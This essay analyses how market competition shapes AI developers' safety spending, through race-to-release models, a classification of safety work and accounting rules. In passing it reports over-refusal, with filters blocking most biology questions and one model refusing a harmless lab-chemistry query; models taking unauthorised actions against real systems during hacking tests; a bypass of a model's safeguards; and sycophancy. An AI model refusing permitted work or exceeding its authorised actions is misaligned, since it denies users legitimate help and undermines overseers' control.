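Developers spend money to protect outsiders even without a legal duty to. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, when most such risk management was voluntary. Some of their managers presumably care about the people at risk, and some may hope to prevent regulation. Market structure could affect this spending, since a company with large rents can afford to act on its founders' conscience, while one that barely covers its costs may not be able to. But another monopolist might pay the money to its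 shareholders instead.

### When customers want less protection

A chimney filter affects a factory's customers only through the price. Some AI safeguards also get in the way of what customers want to do, so competition can reduce protection even though that protection never earned the firm anything.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examines a market with this problem. New York State requires emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to do them. Car owners choose the garage and want their cars to pass. People who breathe the exhaust would prefer an honest test, but they have no say in the choice. The study covers 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010.

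The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages could not compete on price. They wanted the repair work that a loyal customer brings. Servicing and repairing one model of Jeep cost over $2,200 a year, and about half of that was typically gross profit for the garage. Owners whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return the following year.

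Each additional station within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, raised a car's probability of passing by 0.07 percentage points. About 7 per cent of cars failed, so with one more competitor nearby, roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed. The estimate rose to 0.09 points when Bennett and colleagues controlled for the car's age, mileage and model and for the neighbourhood. The first competitor had about three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising up to about the sixth.

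Two further comparisons make cheating, rather than some other difference between crowded and quiet neighbourhoods, the likely explanation. The first is with stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles and so had no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of stations nearby. The second is between older and newer cars. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the car's stored fault codes just before the test, but the car then reports that some of its self-checks are incomplete. The state allowed two incomplete checks on cars built from 1996 to 2000 and only one on newer cars, so the trick worked better on the older cars. An extra competitor raised the older cars' pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer cars' rate.

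New garages responded to competition much more strongly than established ones. The new garages had few regular customers, and about three quarters of them closed within two years. Enforcement did not stop the cheating, although the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

English hospitals also had fixed prices, and competition among them seems to have saved lives. In both markets, competition gave customers more of what they wanted. Patients wanted to survive, which was also in the public's interest, whereas car owners wanted a certificate and the harm fell on other people. When firms compete on quality rather than price, whether competition makes a product safer therefore depends partly on who suffers when it is unsafe.

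Safeguards can drive away legitimate customers. A filter that blocks help with biological weapons will also block some harmless questions from biologists. Suppose a developer earns $10,000 a year from each of 1,000 laboratories. If no rival offers a comparable model, perhaps five laboratories give up on AI because of the filter, which costs the developer $50,000 a year. If a rival offers the same model without the filter, fifty might leave, which costs $500,000 a year. The filter protects the public equally well in both cases, but competition makes it ten times as expensive for the developer. Safeguards that customers never notice, such as better locks on a data centre, don't give them a reason to switch to a rival.

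The study applies even more directly to outside auditors of AI. A developer that can choose among several auditors, and switch after a bad report, is in much the same position as the owner of a smoky car.

### Why waiting has no fixed price

An investor facing great uncertainty can often gain by waiting for more information, since the opportunity will still be there. Tan points out in *The Suicide Region* that the United States and China are instead accelerating their investment in AI while acknowledging that it could end in catastrophe. One reason to hurry is that the opportunity may disappear if they wait.

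Suppose a developer with a monopoly delays a product by a month for testing. If the product would earn $1 billion a year, the delay costs the developer about $83 million in profit. If a rival uses that month to take a tenth of the market permanently, the developer also loses $100 million every later year, which is worth $1 billion today at a 10 per cent interest rate. The delay then costs about thirteen times as much, although the developer spends no more on testing.

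### Choosing a release date

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models this choice over two periods. A developer can release its AI in the first period, which reveals to everyone whether it is safe, or test it privately and decide in the second whether to release it. The private test never raises a false alarm, but it may miss a danger. If a released AI turns out to be unsafe, the developer withdraws it, so the harm occurs only once.

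Let λ be the probability that the product is unsafe and β the probability that the test detects this. A safe product brings the developer a profit of 1 in each period and its customers a benefit of C. An unsafe one does harm D to society, of which the developer has to pay L. If both periods matter equally, the two choices are worth

early release = 2(1 − λ) − λL

waiting = (1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)L

A monopolist therefore prefers early release when

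1 − λ > λβL

The left side is the profit it would give up by waiting, and the right side is the liability that the test would save it. Society's calculation counts customers' benefits and the whole of the harm, so for society early release is better when

(1 − λ)(1 + C) > λβD

Dividing this by 1 + C turns it into the monopolist's condition, provided that L equals D/(1 + C). A monopolist's timing thus matches society's when

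D / L = 1 + C

In words, the harm must exceed the firm's liability in the same proportion as the total benefit exceeds its profit.

A monopolist can be too cautious or too hasty about releasing a product, depending on its liability. Suppose a safe product earns the developer $1 billion a period and is worth another $1 billion to customers, an unsafe one does $20 billion of harm, and the test detects 80 per cent of unsafe products. Society gains from early release if the chance of danger is below 11 per cent, and a developer liable for $10 billion would choose the same cut-off. If it were liable for only $4 billion, it would release early at any risk up to 24 per cent. If it had to pay the full $20 billion, it would release early only if the risk was below 6 per cent, because it would bear all the harm and receive only half the benefit.

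Choi and colleagues then add a second developer. The two products' risks are correlated because developers build their models in similar ways. If only one firm releases early and its product proves safe, that firm keeps more than half the market after the other enters. This first-mover advantage could come from data that users supply or from the trouble of switching products.

To see what competition does, suppose the products are either both safe or both unsafe, with a one-in-ten chance of being unsafe, and the private test is perfect. The whole market is worth $1 billion in profit per period, and the liability for an unsafe product is $10 billion, which the firms share if both release it. Early release then loses the industry $100 million on average in the first period, and it reveals nothing that the test would not. The two firms together would do best to wait. Their average profits over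 both periods, worked out from the model's formulas, are:

| First-period choice | First mover keeps 80% | First mover keeps 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | $450 million each | $450 million each |
| Both release | $400 million each | $400 million each |
| One releases alone | $620 million | $440 million |
| The other waits | $180 million | $360 million |

When the first mover keeps 80 per cent of the market, each firm earns more by releasing early, regardless of what the other does. So both release early, and each ends up $50 million worse off than if both had waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. If the total harm from an unsafe product is $20 billion and customers again gain as much as the firms earn, the public would also be better off if both waited.

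At 60 per cent, each firm does best by copying the other. Both can wait, but if each expects the other to hurry, both will hurry. A firm loses less by releasing alongside a rival than by releasing alone, because the two share the first-period loss. Choi and colleagues attribute this kind of race to fear of missing out, and find that it makes races occur in a much wider range of circumstances.

With a perfect test, a race is certain if

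P × (k − ½) > λL − (1 − λ)

where P is the probability that both products are safe and k is the first mover's later share of the market. The left side is the gain from getting in first, and the right side is the expected loss from an early release. Greater similarity between the two products raises P, because a safe product is then more likely to face a safe rival later, and that is when a head start pays.

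### When each firm waits for the other

Competition can also make firms wait too long for their own good. Suppose the chance that both products are unsafe is 15 per cent, the private test detects only 70 per cent of unsafe products, and the first mover keeps 60 per cent of the market. A firm that releases while its rival waits loses $140 million on average, and the rival makes $340 million by following if the product is safe. If both release, each makes $100 million, and if both wait, each makes about $43 million. Each firm does better by waiting whatever the other does, so both wait and earn less than half of what they would have made if both had released.

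Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, because each developer would prefer that the other experiment on the public. But entry is insufficient only by the standard of the firms' joint profit. With these figures, and again assuming that customers gain as much as the firms earn, the public is better off if both wait whenever the harm exceeds about $23 billion. If the possible harm is large enough and the two periods matter about equally, society does best when nobody releases early. For catastrophic risks, the race is therefore more worrying than free-riding, which may benefit the public.

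Whether firms race or enter too little depends largely on the risk and the first-mover advantage. In the cases that Choi and colleagues examine in most detail, where the liability equals one period's profit, rising risk leads first to races and then to insufficient entry. Once the risk exceeds about 73 per cent, competition makes no difference because no firm would release early. A larger first-mover advantage can turn insufficient entry into a race. Greater similarity between the products tends to strengthen whichever distortion is already present, because it makes both a head start and a rival's experience more valuable. Better testing has no consistent effect.

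### Dividing resources between speed and safety

The firms in this model choose when to release a product but not how much to spend on making it safe. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines the spending choice. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom", a catastrophe that hurts everyone.

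If more firms share the same total resources, each devotes a larger fraction of its own to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda explains in a summary by her policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that they do so because a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

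Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward. It also lowers the chance of doom when there are fewer firms than the critical number, and raises it when there are more. UChicago Harris attributes the lower risk to developers being able to put more into safety alongside capability, but this doesn't explain why they don't do the same in a crowded market.

A simplified race with invented numbers behaves the same way and suggests an answer. Winning safely is worth 1 to the winner, and doom is worth −1 to every firm. The chance of doom is half the share of its resources that the winner put into speed. Firms discount the future at 10 per cent a year, and a firm that put everything into speed would take ten years on average to reach AGI. With two firms, each puts 46 per cent of its resources into speed, and the chance of doom is 23 per cent. With six firms sharing the same total resources,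 each puts 54 per cent into speed, and the chance of doom is 27 per cent.

With six firms, each has only a one-in-six chance of the prize but bears its full loss from doom. Its average payoff when somebody reaches AGI is 0.73/6 − 0.27, or about −0.15. It would rather AGI never arrived, but it can't stop the other five. In this example, the average payoff is zero at the critical number of three firms.

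If every firm has ten times the resources, AGI will arrive fairly soon whatever any one of them does. The two firms look forward to its arrival and hurried partly to bring it closer. That reason is now weaker, so they put relatively more into safety, and the chance of doom falls from 23 to 21 per cent. The six firms dread its arrival and held back partly to postpone it. Holding back now achieves little, so they put relatively more into speed, and the chance of doom rises from 27 to 29 per cent. The changes are small with these numbers, but their direction depends on whether the firms want AGI to come.

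In the model, a developer also has a reason to slow down publicly. If it can commit itself to more safety and less speed, its rivals slow down in response. An announcement alone is not enough, because the developer would be tempted to speed up again once its rivals had slowed down. Anthropic does not intend to slow the frontier alone, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of its share prospectus.

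### Why the models disagree about numbers

Polborn, one of the three researchers, had earlier reached a different conclusion about additional rivals in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In that paper's model, each firm decides how tightly to restrict its AI. Looser restrictions make the AI more powerful but may cross an unknown threshold beyond which it destroys everyone. The risk depends only on the loosest restrictions any firm chooses, so a firm that is stricter than its rivals falls behind without making anybody safer. All the firms end up equally lax, at a level that depends on the most reckless of them.

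A single developer would be more careful than competing ones. But beyond two, additional firms make the race less reckless, because a small increase in power is less likely to decide who wins. With N equally matched firms, the effect of such an increase on a firm's chance of winning is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 for two firms, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. Polborn's condition for a stable outcome implies that two is the worst number of firms whenever they value winning less than they fear catastrophe. If they value winning more than they fear catastrophe, a third firm can make things worse.

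| Model | What firms choose | What competition does |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | When to release | Two firms may release too early or wait too long |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | How to divide resources between speed and safety | More firms mean more speed and more risk |
| Polborn | How tightly to restrict the AI | Two firms are riskier than one, but further firms can reduce the risk |

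In all three models, competition can make developers less careful than a single firm would be, but the models don't support a general rule that each additional rival reduces care further. Choi and colleagues' model never has more than two developers, so it is of little use for judging the effects of breaking up an industry that already has several. Their main analysis also leaves out price competition. A price war would reduce the profits from a head start, so it might weaken the race.

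Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product. A developer can withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but not a model whose weights anyone can download or an AI that has copied itself elsewhere. Early release is a much worse way to learn about harms in those cases. They cite work by the economist Joshua Gans, which found that the case for delay depends on how people learn about harms and whether they can reverse them.

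Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues allow for any number of firms and let them choose how much to put into safety, but their firms race for a single prize. That assumption is a better fit for a developer that believes AGI will settle everything than for one that expects to sell improved models every few months. Their result also depends on speed and safety drawing on the same scarce resources. Money may not be scarce, since Anthropic had $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's account, but computing power and experienced researchers probably are. A safety programme that needs neither of those two, such as paying outsiders to report flaws, could grow without slowing development.

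### What a delay might cost

Anthropic's recent growth gives a rough idea of what a two-week delay would cost. According to Mowshowitz, its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45 per cent more than in the previous quarter. Suppose that this growth came entirely from better models, and that releasing each of them two weeks later would have delayed the growth by two weeks. Revenue for the quarter would then have been about 6 per cent lower, a loss of more than $900 million. At the company's adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent, the lost profit would be about $100 million, or more if costs did not fall in proportion to sales.

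The calculation probably overstates the lost revenue, because some of the growth would have come from new customers for existing models. But even a tenth of $900 million is far more than experts think OpenAI spent on computing to investigate its Hugging Face incident. For a company growing this fast, a delay can easily cost more than the safety work.

Whether the developer loses the money for good depends on how strong the first-mover advantage is, and the evidence on that is mixed. Mowshowitz regards 45 per cent as disappointing by Anthropic's standards and thinks the company's models had slipped relative to its rivals' in practical use. If so, a good deal of new spending moves quickly to whoever has the better model, and a developer that releases a better model late can win that spending back. But PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, estimates that a lead on performance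 tests has a half-life of six to twelve months and that switching costs last longer. A lead with a six-month half-life shrinks by about 11 per cent in a month.

PitchBook gives the example of Anthropic's coding tool, which companies build into the systems that test and release their software and cannot easily replace by changing models. The first-mover advantage is therefore probably larger for coding agents than for chatbots, which most people can switch in a few minutes. This is unfortunate because an agent with access to a company's systems can do more damage than a chatbot and would benefit more from another month of testing.

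## Sorting five kinds of safety work

A month of extra testing and a better lock on a data centre both count as safety spending, but a developer gets different things back from them. Four questions help sort such activities: whose loss does the activity prevent, will buyers pay for it, can anyone reuse the knowledge it produces, and does it delay a release? The first three correspond to the parts of the developer's private return, except that the first also includes losses to outsiders. The fourth covers a cost that depends on rivals. Most activities fit more than one category, so each is best placed in the one that accounts for most of the developer's return.

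### Training on human preferences

A newly trained language model continues a text plausibly, which often isn't what a user wants. Developers improve it by asking people which of several answers they prefer, then training the model to give answers that people would rate highly.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI tried this on GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. Forty contractors wrote good answers to some prompts and ranked the model's answers to others. A second model learned to predict the rankings, and its predictions served as the reward in further training. Raters preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 even when InstructGPT had only 1.3 billion weights. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers about 85 per cent of the time.

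Preference training made InstructGPT both safer and more useful. On tasks such as summarising, it made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21 per cent against 41 per cent). A customer who needs accurate summaries would probably pay for that, and a smaller model is also cheaper to run. Preference training is therefore mainly product quality. The evidence is indirect, though, because the raters were contractors who didn't pay for what they preferred.

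Training a model to refuse dangerous requests fits the category less well, since it mostly protects outsiders and can make the product worse. *Safety Tax* (2025) examined reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Learning to reason had made the models less safe, and further safety training restored their safety but lowered their accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks. Training on outright refusals made them safer than training on a dataset named SafeChain, but reduced their accuracy more.

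Ouyang and colleagues had already found a milder version of this problem, which they called an "alignment tax". InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some tests of reading comprehension and translation, but mixing some of the original kind of training back in greatly reduced the loss. Researchers are now trying similar repairs on reasoning models. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that freezes the weights most important for reasoning during safety training. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training, and proposes a training method meant to avoid any drop. The size of the tax therefore depends partly on technique, and better research could reduce it. For now, the commercial lesson of InstructGPT applies much more to training that makes a model do what customers ask than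 to training that makes it refuse.

### Safety scores that follow capability

The tests that developers use to measure safety also blur the boundary with quality. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each of 26 chat models a capability score that combined its results on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning. For each safety test, they then calculated how closely its ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability. A correlation of 100 per cent means that the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to be less safe.

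| What the safety test measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people would prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans (Discrim-Eval) | 33.2% |
| Avoiding harm in text-based games (MACHIAVELLI) | −49.9% |
| Not just repeating the user's preferred answer (Sycophancy) | −66.8% |

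Ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average, so the first three safety tests follow capability at least as closely as capability tests usually do. A developer could train a larger model for commercial reasons and present its higher scores on these tests as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. An analyst who judged safety spending by such scores would count much ordinary product development as safety work.

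The correlations don't prove that capability caused the higher scores. Developers who could afford the most computing power may also have paid for the most safety training. The negative results are harder to explain this way. More capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, so a developer that wants to reduce flattery has to pay for that separately.

### Interpretability research

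Interpretability work tries to explain how a model arrives at its answers. It is the clearest case of research among the five because its methods usually carry over to later models, customers don't see the work, and a release seldom has to wait for it.

Someone could reply that it has become ordinary engineering, because developers now use it to cut costs. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes an example. The company's classifiers are smaller AI systems that check conversations for dangerous content. The first generation added 23.7 per cent to computing costs and made the model refuse 0.38 per cent more harmless requests. The new generation adds about 1 per cent to costs and refuses 0.05 per cent of harmless requests. For a developer that spends $1 billion a year running its models, the extra cost would fall from $237 million to about $10 million.

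Two changes produced the saving. First, a check that needs little compute now screens every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. Second, the check reads the model's internal activity, an idea from interpretability research, so it reuses computation the model has already done. Any profit-seeking developer would want this saving, but the discovery that internal activity reveals dangerous requests was still research, and the developer couldn't have known beforehand that it would be useful in this way.

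### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Before releasing a model, a developer may test whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into computers. The developer uses the results to help decide who gets access to the model and what safeguards it needs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It kept the biological safeguards it had used on the previous version.

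Testing models for dangerous capabilities is mainly prudential risk control. A developer that unknowingly releases a model that can help people make weapons could lose its business, and few customers would pay extra to know that it had checked. The developer can reuse a good test, but each set of results applies to one model and soon goes out of date. Of the five kinds of work, testing is also the most likely to delay a release, since some of it can't begin until the model is nearly finished.

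The case for counting safety testing as product quality work is that a test for danger can also show customers what a model is good at. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, and it outperformed specialised protein models. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic's launch announcement, presents the result both as promising for gene therapy and as a warning about dangerous viruses. The result would interest drug companies, but Anthropic could have impressed them without testing whether the model would help a terrorist, so the commercial value explains only some of the testing.

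Tests can also harm outsiders. TechSpot reported that Anthropic paused outside evaluations of its models' hacking skills after it and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that earlier models had taken unauthorised actions against real systems during tests. Anthropic restarted the evaluations with more containment and monitoring. A developer that tests more therefore also has to spend more on containment, or the tests may cause the kind of accident they are meant to prevent.

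### Filters against biological and cyber misuse

Anthropic sells the same model under two names. Fable has strong filters and is available to everyone, while Mythos has lighter ones and is available only to vetted organisations. When Fable's filters detect a risky request about biology or computer security, an older and less capable model answers instead. Anthropic keeps this arrangement in the 5.2 versions (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Because the underlying model is identical, comparing the two versions comes close to measuring how much the filters reduce usefulness.

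On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks in fields such as physics simulation and formal proof, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that none of the tasks was about computer security, and argues that the gap is real because each score has a standard error of only about two points. Those errors alone don't quite establish that, because if they were independent, the gap would need to be about 5.5 points to meet the usual statistical standard. But Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which the filters intervened, which is better evidence than the totals. It also said the filters were earlier, less precise versions, so filtering probably lowers scores less now.

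The filters lowered the score less on another test, Agents' Last Exam. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it answered itself. On tasks the filters diverted to the older Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6 per cent, which brought the overall rate down to 22.0 per cent. If Fable 5 would have done equally well on the diverted tasks, the filters reduced its score by 0.8 percentage points.

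Averages like these don't show how unevenly the filters affect different uses. The filters intervened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions at launch, but they blocked almost all questions about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August cut these interventions by about 85 per cent. Even then, the company said Fable wasn't usable for professional biology research.

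A customer whom a filter turns away may find a good substitute at once. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher describes asking several models about saponin, a plant compound that laboratories use to remove human DNA from patients' samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose weights anyone can download, gave answers that an expert graded at 85 per cent, and DeepSeek's cost five cents. The test used one question and one judge, so it is little evidence of how often refusals happen.

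Anthropic has its own strong reason to maintain the filters. Three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on the model because Amazon researchers had found a way round its safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both Fable and Mythos for everyone, and it did not restore general access to Fable until 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that much weaker models could find the same software flaws, so the bypass had revealed no unusual danger. The company still lost nearly three weeks of sales. It then added a stricter filter that interrupts more harmless coding work, which makes commercial sense if a second suspension would cost more than annoying some customers.

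For the developer, filters are mainly risk control, although outsiders get most of the benefit. The developer's motive to pay for them depends on the government being able to force a shutdown, as it does with nuclear plants.

The best argument for counting filters as product quality is that they make a model possible to sell. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said wider access to its Mythos-class models would depend on sufficient safeguards. Fable 5 cost twice as much as the company's Opus models. The filters therefore brought in revenue, but many customers would have paid more for the model without them. Fable and Mythos cost the same per token, but that doesn't show otherwise, because Anthropic sells Mythos only to customers it has vetted.

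Using a crude biology filter also let Anthropic release Fable sooner, though it was worse for biologists. The company estimated that waiting for a much better filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Building the filters still took time from other work. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from several teams to double the number of people working on cyber safeguards.

The filters provide some newer evidence on the overlap that Ren and colleagues found. With its filters on, Fable 5.1 measured slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1, because the older fallback models answered some requests that the newer model would have refused. In one set of simulated attacks that paddo describes, every successful attack came through a fallback model, and none through Fable's 2,826 direct answers. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the filters send the most suspicious requests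 to the fallback. Still, the results suggest that a more capable model can be safer in some respects, while its greater skill at hacking or biology makes the filters more necessary.

### Protecting model weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without paying the developer and can remove its safeguards. Developers try to prevent copying by restricting staff access, securing their data centres and watching for large transfers of data. This work protects the developer's most valuable asset, so it fits prudential risk control, even though a theft might reduce the developer's profits without ruining it. Some business customers may value good security, but it is a credence attribute, which buyers can't easily verify even after purchase.

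The more rivals the developer has, the less it would lose from a theft. Suppose a thief abroad sells a stolen model in a market where profits total $10 billion a year, split equally among sellers with comparable models. A monopolist would lose half its profit, or $5 billion a year. If there were already ten sellers, the victim's annual profit would fall by only $91 million, from $1 billion to about $909 million, and the other nine would each lose the same amount. A more competitive market would therefore weaken this reason to protect the weights.

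The case for treating the security of model weights as protection for outsiders depends on who the thief is. A criminal gang that steals a model to attack hospitals, and never sells access to it, takes no customers from the developer. If nobody traces the attacks to the stolen copy, the hospitals suffer serious harm and the developer almost none. Commercial motives would therefore lead the developer to do far too little to stop such a thief.

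A rival can also copy some of a model's skill by training another model on its answers, which developers call distillation. Fable 5's filters divert requests that look like distillation attempts. Anthropic gives the safety reason that the copies might lack safeguards, but they would also compete with its own products. The filter serves both safety and commercial purposes, so its existence doesn't show which matters more to the company.

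### Joint costs

Economists call an expense a joint cost when it produces several benefits. A farmer who feeds a sheep gets both wool and mutton, and no calculation can show how much of the feed went into the wool. Dividing a safety budget among risk control, quality and research raises the same difficulty. Anthropic's new classifiers, for instance, combine interpretability research with a cheaper way of screening conversations, so there is no single correct figure for interpretability's share of the saving.

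A developer can decide how much to spend without dividing the cost. Suppose that x million dollars of safety training would bring it these returns, also in millions:

total return = 8√x + 6√x + 2√x = 16√x

The three terms are the returns from risk control, quality and research, in that order. The next dollar spent returns 8/√x dollars, and the developer should keep spending until this falls to one dollar, which happens when x is 64, or $64 million.

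An accountant could divide the $64 million in proportion to the benefits, which would put $32 million under risk control. The accountant could also divide it in proportion to what each department would have spent for its own benefit alone, which is $16 million for risk, $9 million for quality and $1 million for research. That would put about $39 million under risk control. Neither rule is wrong, and the choice between them doesn't affect the best total. But if the developer treated the whole programme as risk control, it would stop at $16 million, a quarter of what it ought to spend for its own good.

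The same method can be used to predict how competition would affect spending. If new rivals cut the first return to 4√x and raised the second to 7√x, the developer would spend about $42 million. If they raised the second to 12√x instead, it would spend $81 million. To predict the result, an analyst has to estimate how each return changes, but does not have to decide what kind of spending the training really is. If the training were worth another 16√x to outsiders, the best amount for society would start at $256 million rather than $64 million.

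This reasoning works best when the benefits come in fixed proportions, but a developer can usually change the mix. For example, the developer might collect more training examples of careful coding and fewer of refusing to help with weapons. If competition raised the reward for quality, spending on safety training could rise while the part that protects outsiders fell. An analyst concerned with outsiders therefore has to ask what the next dollar buys as well as how much the developer spends.

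The four questions have these answers for the five activities:

| Activity | Whose loss does it prevent? | Will buyers pay? | Is the knowledge reusable? | Does it cost time? | Best category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human preferences | Mostly customers'; outsiders' where the model learns to refuse | Probably for accuracy, seldom for refusals | The methods are | Some, within normal training | Product quality |
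| Interpretability research | Nobody's at first; the firm's and outsiders' if it succeeds | No | Yes | Rarely | Research |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | The firm's and outsiders' | Seldom | The methods are, but results soon go out of date | Yes | Risk control |
| Filters against misuse | Mostly outsiders'; the firm's if a government can halt sales | Seldom, and some would pay to avoid them | Partly | A crude filter can bring a release forward; a precise one takes longer | Risk control |
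| Protecting model weights | The firm's if the thief competes with it, otherwise outsiders' | Perhaps some businesses | Partly | Probably little | Risk control |

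## How accounts, regulators and courts classify safety spending

An economist can leave a joint cost undivided, but an accountant has to enter every expense under some heading, and a judge has to decide which law applies to an accident. Although accountants and judges aren't trying to work out how competition affects safety, the rules they apply affect developers' incentives. A developer that can earn a tax credit or avoid a lawsuit by doing one kind of safety work has a reason to do more of it, or at least to describe its work as that kind.

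### Research in accounts and tax

American companies follow an accounting standard called ASC 730 for research and development. It defines research as a planned search for new knowledge that the company hopes to use in a new product or process, or in a significant improvement to an existing one. Development means turning that knowledge into a plan or design. The standard covers testing prototypes before production, but not quality control during commercial production, even if that involves a lot of testing, or routine efforts to improve a product already on sale.

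These limits resemble the Frascati criteria, but they suit a factory better than an AI developer. A car maker designs a car once and then inspects each one that leaves the line, so it can easily tell design tests from product checks. An AI developer has no production line, and all its customers use the same weights. A red team that attacks a new model in the last week before release is therefore still testing a design. An accountant could reasonably call that work development, although under the Frascati Manual it would probably count as a final check. Repeating the same attacks every week after release, to make sure the filters still work, is much closer to quality control.

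Companies normally deduct research from profit in the year they pay for it, as they do with most running costs, so classifying safety spending as research doesn't change their operating profit. But it can change their gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. Suppose a developer has revenue of $1 billion and spends $400 million on serving customers and $50 million on monitoring how they use its model. Its gross margin is 55 per cent if it treats the monitoring as a cost of revenue and 60 per cent if it treats it as research. The classification doesn't make anyone safer, but investors like high gross margins, so the developer has a reason to classify the monitoring as research.

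Meta pays contractors to review posts for violence, abuse and other banned content. In its annual reports, it has counted these reviewers under marketing and sales, along with its own advertising. Someone who looked for Meta's spending on user protection in its research budget would miss them. The category is also a poor guide to why Meta pays reviewers, since their job is to keep banned content off the site, not to advertise it.

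The US research tax credit has similar limits. The work must aim to discover technological information, and most of it must consist of experiments meant to improve a product's function, performance, reliability or quality. Work that an economist would call an investment in quality can therefore qualify as research. The law excludes routine quality-control testing and research done after commercial production begins.

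Some of the other exclusions can also rule out AI safety work. Social science research earns no credit, so a study of whether chatbots make lonely people lonelier might not qualify, even though it directly concerns harm to users. Research outside the United States is also excluded, including Google DeepMind's work in London. Rented computing time can qualify if a developer uses it for experiments, but not if the developer uses it to run a finished monitor on customers' requests.

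Under the simpler of two methods, the credit is 14 per cent of this year's qualifying research spending above half the average of the previous three years. An extra $100 million of research earns $14 million now, but it also raises the average for the next three years. That reduces the credit by about $2.3 million in each of those years, leaving a net gain of $7 million before other adjustments. This gain is modest, though it could be enough to justify a programme that nearly pays for itself.

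Classifying work as research has sometimes raised a company's tax bill. From 2022 to 2024, companies had to spread their deductions for American research over five years, with only a tenth allowed in the first. A profitable company that spent $100 million on research could deduct $10 million that year, compared with the full $100 million for routine testing. At the 21 per cent corporate tax rate, the research label added $18.9 million to the company's first-year tax bill, an amount it recovered later. Congress restored the immediate deduction in 2025. A profitable developer might therefore have leaned towards calling a borderline red-team exercise "routine testing" in 2022 and "research" in 2025, even though the work was the same. Developers that were losing money had little tax reason to prefer either label.

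### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic filed a prospectus on 26 October 2026 for a planned public share sale. It gave the first detailed look at the company's accounts, and a chance to see where a developer known for safety records its safety spending.

Much of that spending is probably inside a line called "compute and infrastructure". According to Sacra, an investor-research firm, this line came to $9.863 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against revenue of $16.956 billion. Sacra notes that the line covers more than serving customers, so it can't be used to calculate a gross margin. Sacra's breakdown of the accounts has no line for safety, and "compute and infrastructure" would include both a monitor that watches a model in training and a filter that checks customers' questions, along with the computing power that makes the next model more capable.

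OpenAI's accounts for 2025, which became public through a leak to a journalist, take a different form. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, with a separate line for cost of revenue, about 81 per cent of which went to Microsoft. OpenAI would probably count a filter on customers' requests as a cost of revenue. An investor comparing the two companies' filters would therefore be looking at different headings, even if both companies defined a filter the same way.

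The gaps in disclosure extend beyond safety. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, complain that Anthropic doesn't report how many tokens its models process or what each one costs. They note that American oil producers have to publish their output and average cost per barrel, using common definitions, and they want the same for tokens. A similar rule for safety would be harder to write, because companies can agree on how to count tokens much more easily than on whether a summariser that makes fewer mistakes is a safer product or just a better one.

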